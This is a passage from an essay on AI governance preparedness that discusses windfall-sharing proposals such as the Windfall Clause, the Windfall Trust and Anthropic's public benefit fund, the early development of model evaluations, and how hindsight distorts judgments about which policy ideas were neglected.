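Once people were actively debating how to share AI wealth, they did use the earlier work, though not where it would have mattered most. The Windfall Clause had raised the question of how to put AI profits back into society, and the Future of Life Institute introduced the Windfall Trust as an answer, imagining a fund in which everyone on earth had a share. The Trust has since moved towards practical advice. IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a profile of the Trust's founder, describes it as a "nonprofit policy accelerator" that helps governments prepare for AI's economic effects.

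The clause also reappears in Valenti's *The Intelligence Dividend*, which says it has "mostly sat on the shelf". Valenti would start with a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on electricity used by AI data centres with more than 25 megawatts of AI chips. At $3, a 25-megawatt facility running all year would pay about $660,000. That is little money, but the fee would start building the fund and its public accounts before any company had a windfall to share.

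Senator Sanders did not need the Windfall Clause, because he could draw on Bearer-Friend and Polcz's article. A company making a voluntary promise had no usable text. Eight days after Anthropic announced its fund, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the recipients and governance were still undecided. O'Keefe and colleagues had sketched answers to both questions in 2020, but had not written a contract that Anthropic could adapt. Anthropic might have rejected such a contract, since an outside distributor with enforceable rights would have taken away the flexibility it wanted.

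Governments were also unprepared for large-scale economic disruption from AI. When the Windfall Trust launched its policy atlas, it found "no clear playbook" for responding. Yet by June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei was writing that the main problem in a fast-growing AI economy would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits", according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*.

Model evaluations developed in the opposite order. When Britain announced its taskforce in April 2023, the Alignment Research Center had already tested models and could explain what a test looked like. Even so, the field was not well prepared that spring. One commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that AI progress had created a great deal of political will "for free", but the best anyone could offer was a six-month pause. Anyone demanding that laboratories pass evaluations also needed solid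 descriptions of those evaluations.

Evaluations benefited from having staff early, but also from having AI companies as customers. People refining a windfall contract from 2020 to 2026 would have had no such customers, and might have struggled to stay motivated or keep their funding. The comparison therefore supports preparing a text in advance more than keeping a permanent team for every idea.

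### The problem of hindsight

Later attention to a proposal does not show that neglecting it earlier was wrong. Someone who thought in 2020 that the Senate had a one in ten chance of taking up AI wealth by 2026 could have been right, because events with a one in ten chance sometimes happen. If each of the 53 goals in the 2022 survey had that chance of becoming urgent, about five would do so, and critics would then ask why nobody had prepared those five.

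By a rough estimate, it was worth preparing a little for many ideas. If a usable draft took one person half a year, drafts for all 53 goals would take about 27 person-years. That is 13% of one year's work by the 202 American governance researchers counted in 2025, or roughly five person-years for each draft that somebody eventually needed. The half-year is a guess, some goals are too vague to draft anything for, and a treaty would take far longer than a sample clause. But even if the work took three times as long, the field could have spread it over several years.

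Priorities also go out of date. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* collected answers in October and November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and one of the survey's researchers later regretted that the survey had come first. Answers that were sensible in October might have been poor guides by the following spring, when governments suddenly wanted to hear about AI. Ideas reasonably set aside in 2022 needed to be reconsidered in 2023, but nobody was responsible for doing so.

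The new attention may be to a different problem from the one the original researchers had in mind. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies like public wealth funds partly as insurance against regulation. If he is right, their interest in 2026 is weak evidence that O'Keefe and colleagues were right about mass unemployment or extreme profits, since a company worried about new rules would want the government as a shareholder whether or not AI replaced most workers.

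Hindsight can also make neglect look wiser than it was. International inspection has never come close to adoption, so the people who ignored it look sensible in December 2026. If Britain's talks on a Manchester Compact led the United States and China to ask for a way to check each other's data centres, the decision to ignore inspection would look careless a year later, although what those people knew at the time would not have changed.
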